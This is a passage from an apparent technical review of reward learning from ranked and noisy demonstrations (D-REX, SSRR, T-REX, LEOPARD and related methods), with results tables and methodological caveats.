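### How return falls with noise

D-REX assumes that more noise means a lower return. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, measured the relationship by adding noise to well-trained agents in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. Return fell along an S-shaped curve as noise increased, and the curve's position and steepness depended on the task. A sigmoid with four parameters had an average R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.812 for the relationship that D-REX implies. The robot tasks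 had 20 noise levels, but the Atari games had only five, and four parameters can fit most steady declines over five levels, so the Atari part of this evidence is weak.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, for three trajectories, minimising D-REX's loss puts the middle return exactly halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0, 1 and 100 per cent would therefore give the same spacing as 0, 50 and 100 per cent. This applies when the three returns can take any values, whereas a network that scores individual states must give similar returns to two nearly identical trajectories.

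The delivery robot's demonstrations are worth −0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so equal spacing is wrong here. With the size of the weights fixed, minimizing the loss gives weights of (1, 0), under which A, B and C score 2, 3 and 4. The robot then drives recklessly and earns 3.0 instead of 4.0, but it still beats C. A guarantee based on ranking requires only the order to be right. Pan and colleagues object that even the order may be wrong in complex domains, where return may not fall steadily as noise increases.

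Chen and colleagues' own method, SSRR, first learns a rough reward and policy from the demonstrations. It then adds noise to the policy, fits a sigmoid to the rough reward's scores, and trains the final reward to match that curve. To make the rough reward more reliable, they also train it on noisy behaviour, which covers more states.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
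| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

For both methods, the researchers learned five rewards and trained a policy on the one that correlated best with the true reward, which a real learner could not do because it would not know the true reward.

On Hopper, SSRR's more accurate reward came mostly from better coverage rather than the sigmoid. D-REX's correlation with the true reward rose from −0.02 to 0.88 when it used SSRR's noisy trajectories instead of its own, and SSRR reached 0.94 with the same data. On Ant, switching to SSRR's trajectories lowered D-REX's correlation from 0.62 to 0.20, while SSRR reached 0.97.

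Chen and colleagues also tested SSRR on a physical robot arm. A person guided the arm through five topspin strokes in table tennis, and the learned policy returned the ball 32 per cent faster and with 40 per cent more topspin than the average demonstration. These figures include only the policy's successful strokes.

### Changing the demonstrations

The T-REX paper comes closest to varying the number and spread of rankings. Brown and colleagues saved a trajectory at regular intervals while an agent learned each task, then gave T-REX only the worst of them. The table gives the distance travelled, and its last column approximates the optimum with an agent trained on the true reward.

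| Task | Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | Worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | Worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | Worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant | Worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
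| Ant | Worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

The Ant results show why the shortfall matters. T-REX's policy was about 175 short of the optimum with either the worst 12 or the worst 40 demonstrations. It beat the best of the 12, which was 181 short, but not the best of the 40, which was only 128 short.

Poor demonstrations can also be a disadvantage. On HalfCheetah, T-REX's own distance from the optimum fell from 152 to 138 and then to 56 as the demonstrations improved, presumably because the learned reward became more accurate. However, the better sets also contained more demonstrations and a wider range of quality, so the experiment cannot separate the three effects.

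Brown and colleagues also varied the accuracy of the ranking. On Hopper with nine demonstrations, they randomly swapped neighbours in the ranking, and T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15 per cent of pairs. For the Atari games, they asked online workers to compare videos and took the majority answer. The workers were right about 59 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of eight games.

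Some of this robustness may come from rewarding survival. In Beam Rider, only 63 per cent of the workers' answers were right, but T-REX scored 3,457 with them, slightly more than the 3,336 it scored with a perfect ranking. The constant reward in the D-REX paper, which encourages only survival, scored higher than both. In Enduro, where survival alone earns nothing, 59 per cent of the workers' answers were right, and T-REX scored almost 0 with them, compared with 587 with the perfect ranking.

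Human demonstrations gave mixed results. With correctly ranked recordings of novice players, T-REX beat the best human demonstration in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It did worse than the best demonstration in Ms Pacman and scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, two maze games in which the player has to balance several objectives.

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025), by a separate group from the D-REX team, introduces LEOPARD, which trains one reward on both pairwise preferences and ranked demonstrations. On four simulated tasks, with 16 runs each, LEOPARD outperformed two methods that used the same preferences and demonstrations but could not use the demonstrations' ranking. The best feedback depended on the task. Eight good demonstrations alone worked best on Lunar Lander and Ant, and preferences combined with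 good demonstrations worked best on HalfCheetah. On Cliff Walking, the best mixture also included examples of bad behaviour.

These experiments measure how efficiently a learner uses feedback, not whether it can surpass its demonstrators. The good demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, and the simulated judge followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. LEOPARD also treats good demonstrations as better than anything the agent has done or will do. Once the agent surpasses one of them, that assumption is false and pushes the learned reward in the wrong direction.

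*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) replaces comparisons with ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Its method matches or outperforms earlier rating-based and preference-based methods on simulated robot tasks.

*MAPL* (2026) ranks the same 2,000 pairs of trajectories for a walking robot by different criteria. Policies trained on rankings by speed alone scored almost nothing, and those trained on rankings by smoothness alone had low returns. Policies trained on a combination of speed, smoothness and stability scored nearly twice as high as those trained on the best combination of two criteria. Since the pairs were the same each time, the differences come from how well each ranking followed the true return, and more comparisons by speed alone would not have corrected the learned reward.
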